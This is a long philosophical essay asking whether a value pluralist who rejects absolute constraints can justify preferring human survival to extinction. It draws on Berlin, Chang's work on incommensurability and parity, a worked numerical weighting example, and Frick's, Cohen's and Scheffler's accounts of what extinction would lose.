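# Can value pluralism justify putting human survival before extinction?

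## What the question asks

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, none reducible to another or to one master value. Happiness, liberty, knowledge and friendship are typical candidates. The view usually comes up in arguments about politics or private life, where people have to give up some of one good to get another. It also applies to the choice between a future in which human civilisation continues and one in which humans die out.

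The question is whether a value pluralist who thinks no moral rule holds whatever the consequences can justify the claim that humanity should continue, rather than just wish that it would. She can't add up the good in each future and choose the larger total, because she has no common unit to measure it in. She also can't appeal to an absolute rule against ending humanity, so she needs a less direct justification than either of these.

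Many people think extinction would be a catastrophic tragedy, but they agree much less about why, as Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Billions of people are going to die in any case, many of them horribly. If humanity continues, others will outlive them, but showing what that is worth takes an argument. Pluralists have fewer tools than most for making it.

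### One value or several

A value monist holds that everything good is good because of a single basic value, such as happiness. A utilitarian who takes happiness to be that value thinks friendship and knowledge are worth having only so far as they make lives happier. Nearly everyone, including monists, accepts that many different things are good, but they disagree about what makes them good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), G. E. Moore thought that all good things share a single property of goodness, in varying degrees, and that people compare them by how much of it they have. If he was right, whether humanity should continue depends on amounts of goodness. Nobody could measure those amounts, but it would be clear that they settle the question. Pluralists deny that good things contain amounts of any such shared property.

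An ordinary case shows the difference. A widow asks her husband's doctor whether he suffered at the end, and he did. Honesty is a reason to tell her and kindness is a reason not to. A monist would treat both as routes to one thing, happiness perhaps, and would look for the answer that yields more of it. On the pluralist's view the doctor faces two claims that do not convert into each other. Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford philosopher most closely associated with pluralism, described much the same conflict in an address that The New York Review of Books printed in March 1988: one person believes in always telling the truth, another thinks the truth is sometimes too painful and too destructive, and they may never reconcile their aims. The doctor still has to answer, and she may answer well. But if she chooses kindness she can reasonably regret the honesty she gave up, which would be odd if she had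 only taken the larger of two helpings of the same stuff. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams made this point about regret, and it is one of the main attractions of pluralism. (Monists have room to reply, but the question about extinction takes pluralism as a premise and asks what follows.)

Pluralism is easy to confuse with relativism, the view that values hold only relative to a culture or person and that nobody can judge them from outside. In Berlin's example of relativism, one person prefers coffee, another prefers champagne, and there is no more to be said. The doctor's case is different because a colleague who would have told the widow the truth can still see that kindness matters. A relativist could easily answer the question about extinction, but only by saying that survival is good by the standards of those who want it. A sect that longed for the end of the species would be right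 by its own standards, whereas a pluralist wants to be able to tell the sect that it is mistaken.

Whether Berlin's own pluralism gives her that ability is less clear than he thought. He held that values are both human creations and objective, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* finds his basis for calling them objective unclear. If something is valuable simply because human beings pursue it, the sect's goal seems to qualify too. So the pluralist must also hold that people can be wrong about what is valuable, which the definition of pluralism alone does not imply.

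Berlin also thought that basic values are incommensurable, meaning that they share no common unit of measurement, though this does not rule out comparing them. He denied that any value always takes priority over any other, which limits how strongly a follower of his could argue for survival.

### Giving up absolute rules

Moral philosophers use the word "constraint" for a restriction that may require someone not to do the most good available. A rule against killing one innocent person to save five is an example. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, describe two ways of holding such a rule. In traditional Roman Catholic moral theology, the rule against intentionally killing an innocent person is an absolute constraint, which means that nobody may break it whatever the consequences. Other philosophers give the rule great weight in every case but think it may sometimes be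 broken, especially when that is the only way to avoid catastrophe.

The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed an absolute rule on this subject. In a passage quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, he wrote that nobody may ever make "the existence or essence of man as a whole" a stake in the hazards of action. If Jonas was right, this rule settles the question without any weighing of values. He gave reasons for it, and *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a study of his ethics, examines his attempt to demonstrate that humanity ought to exist. A pluralist who accepts no absolute constraints might adopt some of those reasons but not the absolute prohibition, because she holds that something else at stake could, in principle, be grave enough to count decisively the other way.

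She can still believe that killing people is gravely wrong, and most ways of deliberately ending humanity involve killing a great many of them. But a rule against killing does not cover every route to extinction. People might stop having children, a case that Mogensen takes from the philosopher Nils Holtug, or an asteroid might strike through nobody's fault. Constraints like this rule belong to deontology, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) defines as a kind of theory about which choices are morally required, forbidden or permitted. Someone could know which choices those are without knowing whether it is better that humanity continues.

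Absolute rules can also count against survival. If the only way to save the species were to kill one innocent person, the traditional Catholic rule would forbid it. A pluralist who drops absolute rules therefore gives up a protection for humanity but also removes an obstacle to saving it.

A pluralist who accepts no absolute constraints goes further than Berlin did. In his address in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that people must set priorities, "never final and absolute", but also that there is no justification for compromise over slavery or the Nazi gas chambers. He had in mind a minimum without which societies could scarcely survive. She can condemn these things as strongly as he did, but she must give a reason each time.

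### Which worlds to compare

"Should humanity continue?" is too vague to answer, and Mogensen's report contains the most careful attempt to make it precise. He compares possible worlds, which are roughly complete histories of everything. These worlds share the actual world's past and differ in whether human beings go extinct at or before some future date *t*. Life appeared on earth in all of them, so Schopenhauer's complaint that it would have been better if life had never appeared there is beside the point.

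Supposing that humanity survives until *t* leaves open how long it survives afterwards. It reaches *t* with whatever prospects it then has, so the future at stake can be enormously long even if *t* is fairly near. Mogensen sees reasons to choose a near date, because people have more control over the near term and the present period may be unusually dangerous.

The meaning of "not going extinct" is puzzling, because if humanity had escaped on the fatal day, the same cause might well have finished it off soon afterwards. Extinction on any particular day then seems to be almost no loss. Mogensen borrows his answer from Jeff McMahan's work on the harm of death. Suppose a young woman steps off the kerb without looking and a bus kills her. To judge what she lost, we should imagine that there was no bus, rather than that she died of her injuries a few weeks later. In the same way, the world where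 humanity survives is a world without the war or the plague, so far as we can remove it and leave the rest of history in place. This works badly for slow causes such as global warming, because we cannot sensibly remove the warming that has already happened.

Removing the cause of extinction, as this method does, also removes many of the futures in which the disaster happens and people live on in the ruins. Survival in those futures might come with terrible losses of liberty or happiness, so they are hard cases for a pluralist, and leaving them out of the comparison will make survival look somewhat better than it should.

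The word "human" is harder to define. Mogensen imagines a far future with no living members of *Homo sapiens* but with billions of minds running on computers. These minds were originally made by scanning human brains, and they keep a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. Many would hesitate to call that extinction. Mogensen argues that the right definition depends on why one cares about human survival. Someone who wants to conserve an existing thing of value will look for descendants who resemble present people in mind and body, and won't count radically alien ones. Someone who cares about which values govern the future can accept even very strange descendants, provided that they became strange for good reasons. A pluralist may well care about both, so a single future could count as survival in one respect and as extinction in another. If *t* is near, the problem mostly goes away,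 since for the next century or so the end of humanity and the end of *Homo sapiens* very probably coincide.

Survival is also a gamble that could go well or very badly. In the simplest treatment that Mogensen describes, one assigns a probability and a numerical value to each possible future, then compares the expected value of survival with that of extinction. The pluralist has no numerical values that cover everything she cares about. Mogensen doesn't insist on expected value, but both he and the pluralist need some way of valuing uncertain prospects.

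### An empty world and an inhabited one

Humans could go extinct while other sentient animals survive. A pathogen engineered to kill people would probably spare distantly related animals, because genetic distance makes it hard for diseases to jump between species. Mogensen cites Toby Ord's estimate that engineered pandemics make up a fifth of the total risk this century. He counts every being with moral status, human or not, towards the value of the future.

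Human survival can be compared with two alternatives. One is an empty world, in which no creature remains for whom anything could go well or badly. The other is a world where other beings remain, such as animals, a later species that masters technology as humans did, or perhaps digital minds that derive nothing from human psychology. How empty a world is depends partly on one's ethics. A planet covered in forest but without animals is empty if moral status requires sentience, as many philosophers think, but not if organisms without mental lives also have moral standing, as a minority believe.

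An argument may show that human survival is better than an empty world without showing that it is better than a world inhabited by other beings. For example, someone might defend survival on the ground that without humans nobody would be left to enjoy music or understand mathematics. That may be a good reason to prefer survival to an empty world, but it doesn't show that humans should survive in preference to other beings who make music and prove theorems. Arguments for extinction can also ignore who would remain. R. N. Smart, attacking the view that only suffering counts, remarked that on this view it would be better to kill every human painlessly, since each would otherwise suffer something. Mogensen notes that the argument as it stands overlooks animals, whose suffering might continue or even grow.

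Which contrast is being considered also depends on how "human" is defined. The conservationist may think the world of scanned minds already belongs to other beings, while someone who cares about how values pass from one generation to the next may see it as humanity's own future.

### How strong a claim

Even with the worlds fixed, "humanity should survive" could mean several things. Four versions are worth separating, from the most modest to the most demanding:

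1. Survival is better. Once all the reasons are in, they favour the world in which humanity continues.
2. Survival has presumptive priority. People should choose it unless someone shows strong enough reasons against it.
3. Survival has threshold priority. It outweighs other values until what they have at stake passes some level.
4. Survival has lexical priority. It outweighs any amount of any other value.

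Suppose that only a permanent and fairly brutal world government could prevent extinction. Someone who believes only that survival is better, given normal expectations about the future, has to weigh this case afresh and may decide either way. Someone who grants survival a presumption will support the government until a critic makes the case against it, and will still support it if the argument is inconclusive. Someone who gives survival threshold priority will support the government unless the oppression is bad enough to pass the threshold, and someone who gives it lexical priority will support the government however bad the oppression is.

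The claims are ordered by how much they demand, but a more demanding claim does not always entail the less demanding ones. A presumption, for instance, guides action while the argument is unfinished, much as a court acquits when the prosecution has not proved its case. Someone can accept the presumption and later find that the reasons defeat it. The plain claim that survival is better gives no such guidance to someone who cannot yet tell whether it is true, and pluralists should expect to be in that position fairly often.

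Rawling's *Deontology* describes threshold constraints, which forbid a kind of act only up to a certain point. Threshold priority for survival applies the same idea to outcomes, so a pluralist who defends it has to say what the threshold measures. A utilitarian could state it in units of suffering. The pluralist has to state it separately for each value, as a certain amount of torment or a certain loss of freedom, and may find no sharp line for any of them.

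Lexical priority is named after the way a dictionary orders words, by the first letter and then by the second only when the first letters match. Rejecting absolute constraints doesn't rule it out, because it ranks outcomes rather than forbidding acts, and it could recommend breaking every rule if humanity's survival required it. Pluralism as such doesn't exclude it either. John Stuart Mill suggested that no quantity of lower pleasures outweighs the higher ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats gaps of this kind as support for the idea that values are plural. Berlin's version of pluralism does exclude lexical priority, because he thought that no value always comes first.

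The lexical claim is harder to accept when choices involve risk. If survival outweighs any amount of anything else, then even a one-in-a-billion reduction in the chance of extinction seems to as well, and people would have to give up music or privacy for that reduction. A defender could restrict the claim to choices between certain survival and certain extinction, but real choices almost never involve such certainty.

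A pluralist need not make the same claim about both kinds of world. They could hold that human survival has threshold priority over an empty world, but claim only a presumption in its favor, or nothing at all, when the alternative is a world of other flourishing beings.

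## Comparing outcomes without a common measure of value

To defend even the most modest version of the claim that humanity should survive, a pluralist has to compare a future that has people in it with one that doesn't. She has no common unit of value, but that doesn't by itself rule out the comparison. A square's diagonal is longer than its side, even though no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both.

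The Pythagoreans first used the word "incommensurable" for the side and the diagonal of a square. When the side is 1, the diagonal is √2, which is not a ratio of whole numbers. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, points out that the real numbers put both lengths on one scale, so the square was never a true case of things that share no scale. Values may be such a case. Still, people could see that the diagonal was longer without a common unit, before they had numbers that covered both lengths.

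### What "incommensurable" means

Chang counts six different ideas that philosophers have called "incommensurability". Berlin sometimes meant that people cannot fully realise two values together, such as justice and mercy. Other writers mean that values don't reduce to a single one, which is just pluralism, or that a gain in one value cannot make up for a loss in another. Some mean that one value trumps another, either always or above some threshold. Threshold priority for survival would need the threshold kind of trumping. Chang recommends keeping the word for values that no cardinal scale can measure together. A cardinal scale, like a ruler or a thermometer, shows how much two things differ as well as their order.

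The claim that values lack a common measure can be weak, meaning that no single unit measures all values, or strong, meaning that no unit measures even two values together. Aristotle held something like the weak form when he denied that money could measure everything, though he thought it might work well enough for practical purposes.

Neither form stops a pluralist from ranking outcomes. She can judge the end of all human knowledge worse than the loss of one beetle species without knowing how many species would have to be lost to reverse the order. A ranking like this, which doesn't measure how far apart the outcomes are, is called ordinal. She may also be able to give a range for how much better one thing is than another. Chang reports that Derek Parfit thought we can compare two poets fairly precisely, but a poet and a historian only imprecisely. An imprecise comparison is still enough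 to rank a very great poet above a hopeless historian.

Calling two options "incomparable" is a stronger claim than saying they lack a common measure of value. Chang calls two options incomparable when neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other positive value relation holds between them. People often use the word more loosely. Someone who says that friendship can't be compared with money usually means that friendship is worth far more, which, as Chang notes, is a comparison. If the two really were incomparable, money would be no worse than friendship. Likewise, anyone who calls human survival "beyond comparison" with economic growth has already ranked the two.

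Chang also insists that one outcome can be better than another only in some respect, which she calls the covering consideration, just as one stick can be longer or heavier than another but not simply "greater". She thinks this respect must have content, while philosophers such as James Griffin and Joseph Raz think a bare heading like "value" is enough. Her example is an emergency-room doctor who could save more lives by working twenty hours a day instead of sixteen. If the doctor goes home and has a good dinner, she hasn't misjudged the worth of human life against the worth of dinner. The relevant consideration in her situation is a whole life with several values in it, and no abstract ranking of "life" over "food" settles how she should spend the evening.

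When we compare survival with extinction, the covering consideration might be how good the history of the world is from some date onwards, or how well things go for the people alive at that date. The choice between these can change the result of the comparison. A pluralist can use a covering consideration without accepting a master value, because the values it covers need not be forms of a single value. For example, "goodness as a career" covers both salary and pleasant colleagues, though neither is a form of the other.

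### Parfit's reply to Gray

The political philosopher John Gray read Berlin as saying that incommensurable values can't be compared at all. According to a machine-written abstract of Parfit's 1991 reply in the *Times Literary Supplement*, Parfit charged Gray with confusing incommensurability with incomparability. Great artists from different traditions may belong in the same league, with none better than the others and no two exactly equal, while all are clearly better than their minor contemporaries. Gray had claimed that incommensurability rules out talk of progress or decline from one tradition to another. Parfit thought this would follow only if there were no truths at all about relative merit across traditions, and that Berlin did not believe this.

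Gray had some support for his usage. His later book on Berlin began from Raz, who wrote that to call two values incommensurable is to say "that they cannot be the subject of comparison". A reviewer in The New York Review of Books replied that Berlin compares values all the time, and that all three men mean only that no single scale ranks them. The reviewer seems right about Berlin but too charitable to Raz, who does think that some options are neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. By then Gray himself saw the difference. The Mises Review quotes him conceding that someone could accept many conflicting goods and still deny that they are incomparable. A defender of survival needs this view, and the review complains that Gray set it aside as less interesting without refuting it.

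Berlin's own statements mostly support Parfit. In *Pluralism and Liberalism*, Berlin and Williams (1994) respond to two claims a critic might attribute to them. They accept that reason does not require any one value to take priority in every conflict, but they call it "obviously false" that in each particular conflict there is nothing reasonable to say about which value should prevail. Justice should often take priority over loyalty, but not always, and reasonable people can discuss whether it should in a given case.

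Berlin's letters offer only limited support for ranking survival above extinction. In an October 1991 letter to the philosopher Charles Larmore, included in *More Explaining*, Berlin said that when he must choose between liberty and equality, choosing one shows that he ranks it higher in that context. This makes ranking compatible with pluralism, but if choosing shows the ranking, a person who chose extinction would rank it higher too, and nobody could use the ranking to argue that they were wrong. A few months later he told his editor, Henry Hardy, that one can give reasons for putting some ultimate values in second or third place, but that "in the end one sometimes has to plump". A pluralist defending survival wants to rely on such reasons for as long as she can before simply choosing.

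### The small-improvement argument

Two options can be comparable without a common unit of value, but some pairs may still be impossible to rank. Chang's *Hard Choices* illustrates the best-known argument that such pairs exist with two desserts. Suppose you taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. You then add whipped cream to the pie, which improves it. If the two had been exactly equal, the improved pie would now be better than the sorbet. But you may taste both again and still find neither better, in which case they weren't equal to begin with.

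The same steps work for possible worlds. Let A be a human future with fine music and science, a good deal of misery and not much forest. Let B be a planet without people but with abundant wildlife. Suppose someone thinks about both for a long time and judges as follows:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, which is A with one more excellent string quartet, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
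4. So A and B are not equally good. If they were, anything better than A would also be better than B.
5. So A is not better than B, not worse, and not equally good. The two are unranked.

The argument seems valid provided that "better" refers to the same respect throughout. If the quartet added something irrelevant to the comparison, the third premise would be true for an uninteresting reason. The judgements in premises 1 and 3 are more open to doubt, because one of the worlds may be better even if the person can't tell which.

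Chang answers that you have authority over what tastes better to you right now, so you can't be ignorant of it. She makes the same point about a choice between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches. But nobody has that kind of authority over the history of the world, so the point doesn't carry over. For cases like this she relies on "practical certainty", which is enough confidence given what is at stake. You can be certain enough that you turned off the kitchen lights to keep walking to work, but you would want to be much surer that you hadn't left a baby in a hot car. Chang says practical certainty is harder to reach when the stakes are higher, and they are higher for extinction than for the baby. Ignorance is therefore a much better explanation here than in the case of taste, and a pluralist who finds survival and extinction unranked should take seriously the possibility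 that she has failed to see which is better.

### From Michelangelo to Talentlessi

Even if some pairs of outcomes are unranked, they may still be comparable. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues that two options can be comparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this fourth relation parity. To show that a pair is on a par, she first has to show that it is comparable.

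Her argument, as set out in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice* (Boot 2008), begins by comparing a notable instance of one value with a nominal instance of another. Mozart and Michelangelo are notable for creativity. Talentlessi, an invented painter, is so bad that he counts as creative in name only. It may be unclear how Mozart compares with Michelangelo, but Mozart is certainly more creative than Talentlessi. So a composer and a painter are not incomparable merely because one composes and the other paints.

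The chaining argument extends this result. It uses a series of imagined painters from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last in the same respects. According to Chang's difference principle, a small difference along one dimension can't make a comparable pair incomparable. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, so he is comparable with the next painter, and so on up to Michelangelo. If the small-improvement argument has already shown that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is better and that they aren't equal, then they are on a par.

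The weak point is the difference principle. Boot tests it on two careers scored for salary and working environment. Career A scores (10, 5) and career B scores (5, 10). A third, career C, scores (1, 5), which is worse than B on both counts, so comparing them requires no trade-off. If C's salary rises one point at a time, then once it passes 5, C has a better salary than B but a worse working environment. Comparing them now requires deciding how much salary makes up for the worse environment, which believers in incomparability say can't be done. A series of small steps has therefore turned an easy comparison into a disputed one.

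Chang had already tried to meet this objection by requiring each comparison in the chain to involve a trade-off from the start. Boot replies that the trade-off may be only nominal. If C pays a few cents more than B and has a far worse office, we can judge B better by ignoring the cents, without weighing salary against environment. As the difference in pay grows, we can no longer ignore it, and the easy case doesn't show that we can weigh it against environment. Boot claims only that the chain fails to show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, not that they are incomparable.

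The chain is even weaker when it compares worlds. A nominal human future might be one cold village whose people live short, painful lives and know a handful of songs. Most people would rank a planet full of thriving wildlife above it, I think even those who care a great deal about human culture. That judgement shows that a human future and a world without people can be comparable. But to get from the village to a flourishing civilisation, we have to add cities, sciences and written history, which bring in values the village lacked. Chang accepts that the difference principle fails when a change does this. So the chain gives little support to the idea that survival and extinction are on a par in the hard cases.

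### Vagueness and true incomparability

John Broome explains the hard cases by vagueness. No exact number of grains makes a heap, and for some piles it is neither true nor false that they are heaps. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that A is better than B. The small-improvement argument alone can't rule this out, as Chang grants in a later paper. Vagueness may also undermine the chaining argument. Removing one grain from a heap leaves a heap, but anyone who repeats that step often enough ends up calling a single grain a heap. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) argues that the chaining argument goes wrong in the same way, because "is comparable with" is vague. Elson also argues that Chang's defence deals with only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument.

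Chang replies that vagueness would make hard choices too easy. If it is indeterminate whether a man is bald, we can stipulate an answer, and no substantive question remains. If it were merely indeterminate which of two careers was better, we could settle that arbitrarily too, but we would still wonder how they really compared. Her point has some force when applied to extinction, since few people would be content to settle the future of the species by making the word "better" more precise. But a defender of vagueness can deny that indeterminacy permits arbitrary choice when so much is at stake, so Chang's reply doesn't refute Broome.

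Raz more simply treats hard cases as cases of incomparability. He thinks we can use reason to identify the eligible options, those with enough to be said for them, but the will must then choose among them. Raz still considers that choice justified, while Boot thinks it is only partly justified, because the reasons for the chosen option don't outweigh the reasons for the one given up. Boot adds that parity wouldn't help, since it too leaves the final choice to the will.

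In a hard case, the claim "survival is better" is false if Raz or Chang is right, and neither true nor false if Broome is right. Since none of these views makes the claim true, their disagreements matter less than one might expect to someone asking whether survival is better. How to choose in such a case is a separate problem, and it is more urgent to find out how many cases are hard.

### When every weighting agrees

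A pluralist may think there are several reasonable ways to weigh her values, none of them uniquely correct. She can still rank some outcomes by a unanimity rule: A is better than B if A ranks higher under every reasonable set of weights. If some reasonable weights favour A and others favour B, the rule leaves A and B unranked.

Here is an invented example with three values, each scored from 0 to 10.

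| | Human achievement | Freedom from suffering | Wild nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Extinction | 0 | 5 | 8 |

The extinct world still has animals in it, some of them in pain, which is why it gets only 5 for freedom from suffering. Call the weights *a*, *b* and *c*, in the order of the columns, and let them sum to 1. To find survival's lead, multiply the difference in each column by its weight and add:

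9*a* − 2*b* − 4*c*

If every weighting is admissible, survival can't win unanimously, because someone could put all the weight on wild nature and extinction would lead by 4. So suppose each weight must be at least some minimum, *m*. Survival then does worst when human achievement and freedom from suffering get only the minimum and wild nature gets everything else, which is 1 − 2*m*. In that worst case its lead is

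9*m* − 2*m* − 4(1 − 2*m*) = 15*m* − 4

This is above zero only if *m* is more than 4/15 (about 0.267). The table gives the worst case for four values of *m*.

| Minimum weight *m* | Worst-case weights (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Survival's total | Extinction's total | Survival's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 5.33 | 4.33 | +1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 5.2 | 4.7 | +0.5 |
| 4/15 | 4/15, 4/15, 7/15 | 5.07 | 5.07 | 0 |
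| 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 4.8 | 5.8 | −1 |

With a minimum of 0.3, survival is better. With a minimum of 0.2, the two are unranked, because equal weights favour survival and the weights in the last row favour extinction. The verdict changes because the lower minimum admits more weightings, not because either world has changed.

The rule also reproduces the small-improvement pattern. If the minimum stays at 0.2 and survival's score for human achievement rises from 9 to 10, the new future is better than the old one under every admissible weighting. But it still trails extinction by 0.8 in the worst case, so the two remain unranked. Even a perfect score for achievement can't close that gap. If survival's score for wild nature rises from 4 to 6 instead, survival leads by 0.2 in its worst case. In this example, protecting wild nature would therefore do more to secure the case for survival than adding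 to human achievement.

### Which weightings to admit

Requiring each of the three weights to be more than 4/15 is demanding. Because the weights sum to 1, the smallest can be at most 1/3, so it must fall between 4/15 and 1/3, and no value can have as much as half the weight. If each possible weighting is a point in a triangle, only 4 per cent of the triangle meets this requirement. Survival ranks first in about 57 per cent of the whole triangle, so a majority rule would favour it, but covering most of the triangle is not a reason to believe that survival is better.

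Pluralism itself excludes very few of the extreme weightings. Someone who holds that all three are basic values can't give any of them a weight of zero, but she could give one of them a weight of one hundredth. If that is the minimum weight, survival's worst case is a deficit of 3.85.

She could instead say that human achievement matters at least as much as either of the other two. Survival then scores at least 1 higher than extinction under every remaining weighting, and she doesn't have to name a minimum. This appeals to a pluralist because it requires only an order of importance among the weights. But it also assumes much of what she set out to show, and a conservationist who cares more about wild nature has no reason to accept it.

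A more promising way is to start from easier comparisons and reject any weighting that gets them wrong. Imagine a gentler human future that scores (6, 5, 5). It matches extinction on suffering and has somewhat less wild nature, but it contains much that people value. If we are confident that this future is better than extinction at (0, 5, 8), then 6*a* must be greater than 3*c*, so human achievement must weigh more than half as much as wild nature. That excludes the weighting in the last row of the table, where achievement's weight of 0.2 is only a third of wild nature's 0.6. With the minimum weight still at 0.2, survival's worst case improves from −1 to about −0.6. This one judgement doesn't settle the matter, but several might. However, the people whose weightings we want to exclude are the most likely to reject those judgements, and we would need an argument against them beyond calling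 them unreasonable.

Berlin also thought that ultimate values must be ends that other human beings could understand someone pursuing. This test might exclude the man in one of his letters whose sole aim is to destroy everything blue, but it won't exclude someone who gives most of the weight to wild nature, because we can understand that person. Whatever test a pluralist uses, she should choose it before she works out which outcome it ranks higher. If she settles on a minimum of 0.3 because it makes survival rank higher, she has assumed her conclusion.

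### What the numbers take for granted

A strict pluralist may object that the example assumes too much by scoring human achievement at 9. The score requires that achievement comes in amounts and that each point on the scale is worth the same. It is far from clear that the gap between no music and folk songs is a specific multiple of the gap between folk songs and Bach.

The scores also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose we score wild nature out of 20, so that survival gets 8 and extinction gets 16. The outcomes are the same, but survival's lead is now 9*a* − 2*b* − 8*c*, so it loses when the weights are equal. Equal weights satisfy every possible minimum, so no minimum can now make survival win unanimously. We could cancel the change by halving the weight of nature relative to the others. But this shows that "at least 0.3" means nothing until we specify how much of each value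 a point represents, which already requires comparing the values.

A deeper objection is that each set of weights is itself a common measure, because it sets how many points of wild nature make up for a point of human achievement. The unanimity rule avoids choosing one such measure by using many of them. That fits the weak claim that no one unit is right for all values, provided each weighting is treated as only a rough model of a reasonable judgement. It doesn't fit the strong claim that two values have no rate of exchange, even a temporary one.

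Another difficulty is that the weights are fixed. Berlin and Williams say that a value may have more weight in some circumstances than in others. Wild nature might matter more when hardly any is left, and great art might matter less in a society that tortures people. The formula can't reflect either possibility, because it adds the three values separately and gives each point on a value's scale the same weight. It also couldn't represent a threshold if some amount of agony were so bad that no achievement could outweigh it.

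A pluralist persuaded by these objections can drop the numbers but keep the idea of unanimity, asking whether every reasonable way of balancing the values at stake in the actual circumstances favours survival. This is closer to how Berlin and Williams describe practical judgement, and it requires no rate of exchange between values. It is also much harder to check. When two people disagree about the answer, they have no formula for finding where their reasoning differs, and each may suspect the other of counting as reasonable only the views that support their own answer.

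## What would be lost if humanity ended

The worked example in the last section scored two futures on human achievement, suffering and wild nature. It was too crude because it counted everything in favour of survival as achievement. Philosophers who think extinction would be bad disagree about what would be lost, and the answer affects what could outweigh the loss.

Nobody can prevent extinction forever. In *A good exit*, Toby Handfield points out that the Sun will engulf the Earth in about five billion years, and that people who escaped to other stars would eventually run out of usable energy. So we should compare extinction soon with extinction later, and ask what the extra history would contain.

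### The lives nobody would live

If humanity had died out in 1900, all the good in the lives of everyone born since would never have existed. James Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, uses this example to introduce the welfare aggregation view, on which the value of humanity's future is the total welfare of the people in it. A pluralist can agree that future welfare is a reason for survival, perhaps a very strong one, without agreeing that it is the only one.

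Total welfare, taken alone, is an odd reason for wanting humanity to last. Handfield imagines two human histories. In one, a population the size of New York breeds fast and soon dies out. In the other, a population the size of Swindon, a fairly small English town, lasts far longer. Each life in one history can be paired with an equally good life in the other, so total welfare is the same. Handfield sees no reason to prefer either. But someone worried about extinction would hardly be reassured to learn that all future people could live within the next few centuries.

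If extinction only means a smaller total amount of good, gains elsewhere can make up for the loss. Michael Da Silva argues that on most plausible consequentialist theories, which judge acts by their outcomes, large enough gains for the present generation could justify hastening extinction, in some circumstances even when humanity would otherwise have had a long and prosperous future. Many people also doubt that adding a happy person makes the world better. If they are right, the smaller total is a much weaker reason to prevent extinction.

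### Valuing humanity without multiplying people

In *On the survival of humanity*, Johann Frick (2017) says creating more happy people often makes the world neither better nor worse. He argues instead that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. He has in mind our capacities for language and rational thought, our sensitivity to moral reasons, our art and science, and our sense of history. He says we can respond properly to something with final value by cherishing and protecting it, without wanting more instances of it. Someone who loves the Great Sphinx of Giza wants it to last but needn't want a second one. Likewise, valuing humanity gives us a reason to sustain it, but not to make it as numerous as possible.

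The Sphinx example comes from *‘Humanity’*, where the critic Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that the comparison fails because humans die. If Frick means we should cherish individual humans, we could do that and still let the species end with them. If he means we should cherish humanity as a whole, he has to explain how it can last without new people. She compares humanity to a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old ones.

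I think the forest example supports Frick. Loving a forest gives someone a reason to replace its dying trees, but not to plant the next valley. Similarly, valuing humanity can give us a reason to have enough children to keep it going without giving us a reason to have more. It is unclear how many children would be enough. Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can survive and have children but can never rebuild the population. She doubts that this would satisfy anyone who worries about extinction.

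In a note, Frick reports a different difficulty, raised by the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. People can value a concert for its own sake, and savour it, without wanting it to go on indefinitely. Frick suggests that cherishing is the right attitude to things that can last a long time if people look after them, such as persons, species and languages. That is plausible for languages, but someone who sees human history as more like a performance could grant that it has final value and still feel no duty to prolong it.

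Frick says the reason to sustain humanity is a reason for it to survive "in a flourishing state", and that this reason would presumably be "outweighed or cancelled" if our descendants' lives were not worth living. The reason would still have some weight if it were outweighed, but not if it were cancelled. He doesn't say how strong the reason is.

### Conserving what already exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that we should often keep valuable things even when we could replace them with better ones. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) says we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to us, as well as for the amount or type of value in it. He adds more briefly that some things should be accepted as given. Handfield applies this attitude to our languages, practices and works of art. Extinction would end many of them, and a conservative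 in Cohen's sense would regret that even if something better took their place.

Some critics doubt that Cohen's examples need his principle. Reuben Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that a consequentialist can explain many of them by counting a thing's history as part of its value. For example, an old cathedral might be worth more than a handsomer replica because of what happened there, so someone who keeps the cathedral isn't choosing the less valuable building. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) also finds that Cohen's cases don't favour his thesis over standard theories of value, but it offers another case that does, for people who share his attitude. Jacob Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, thinks the best explanation concerns how destruction affects the valuable object itself. The pluralist needn't settle this when the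 alternative is an empty world, because nothing better would replace what was lost, but it matters much more if other beings would take our place.

Felix Westeren (2025), in *Preserving value in the face of climate change*, makes a related case from openly pluralist premises, arguing that some things have irreplaceable value and that climate policy should give priority to preserving them. It can be hard to tell which things are irreplaceable. Westeren begins with the poplars at Binsey, near Oxford, whose felling Gerard Manley Hopkins mourned in a poem as a permanent loss. People have replanted them twice since. Humanity is more plausibly irreplaceable, because nobody would be left to restore it. But even if irreplaceable things have priority over replaceable ones, they needn't have priority over everything.

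Handfield supposes that a meteorite is certain to wipe out humanity, but that the contents of the Uffizi Gallery in Florence could survive for a while afterwards if one person first suffered a painful kick in the shins. He finds it very hard to believe that the pictures would be worth the kick. If he is right, objects that outlasted us would keep little of their value, and the conservative's concern is mostly with paintings that people still look at and languages that people still speak, which require human survival.

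### What the living would lose

Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) asks how extinction would affect people who would not live to see it. In his doomsday case, you will live a normal lifespan, but you know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler expects that you would be horrified and that many of your activities would come to seem pointless. You might stop looking for a cure for cancer, for instance, if finding one would probably take longer than the time left.

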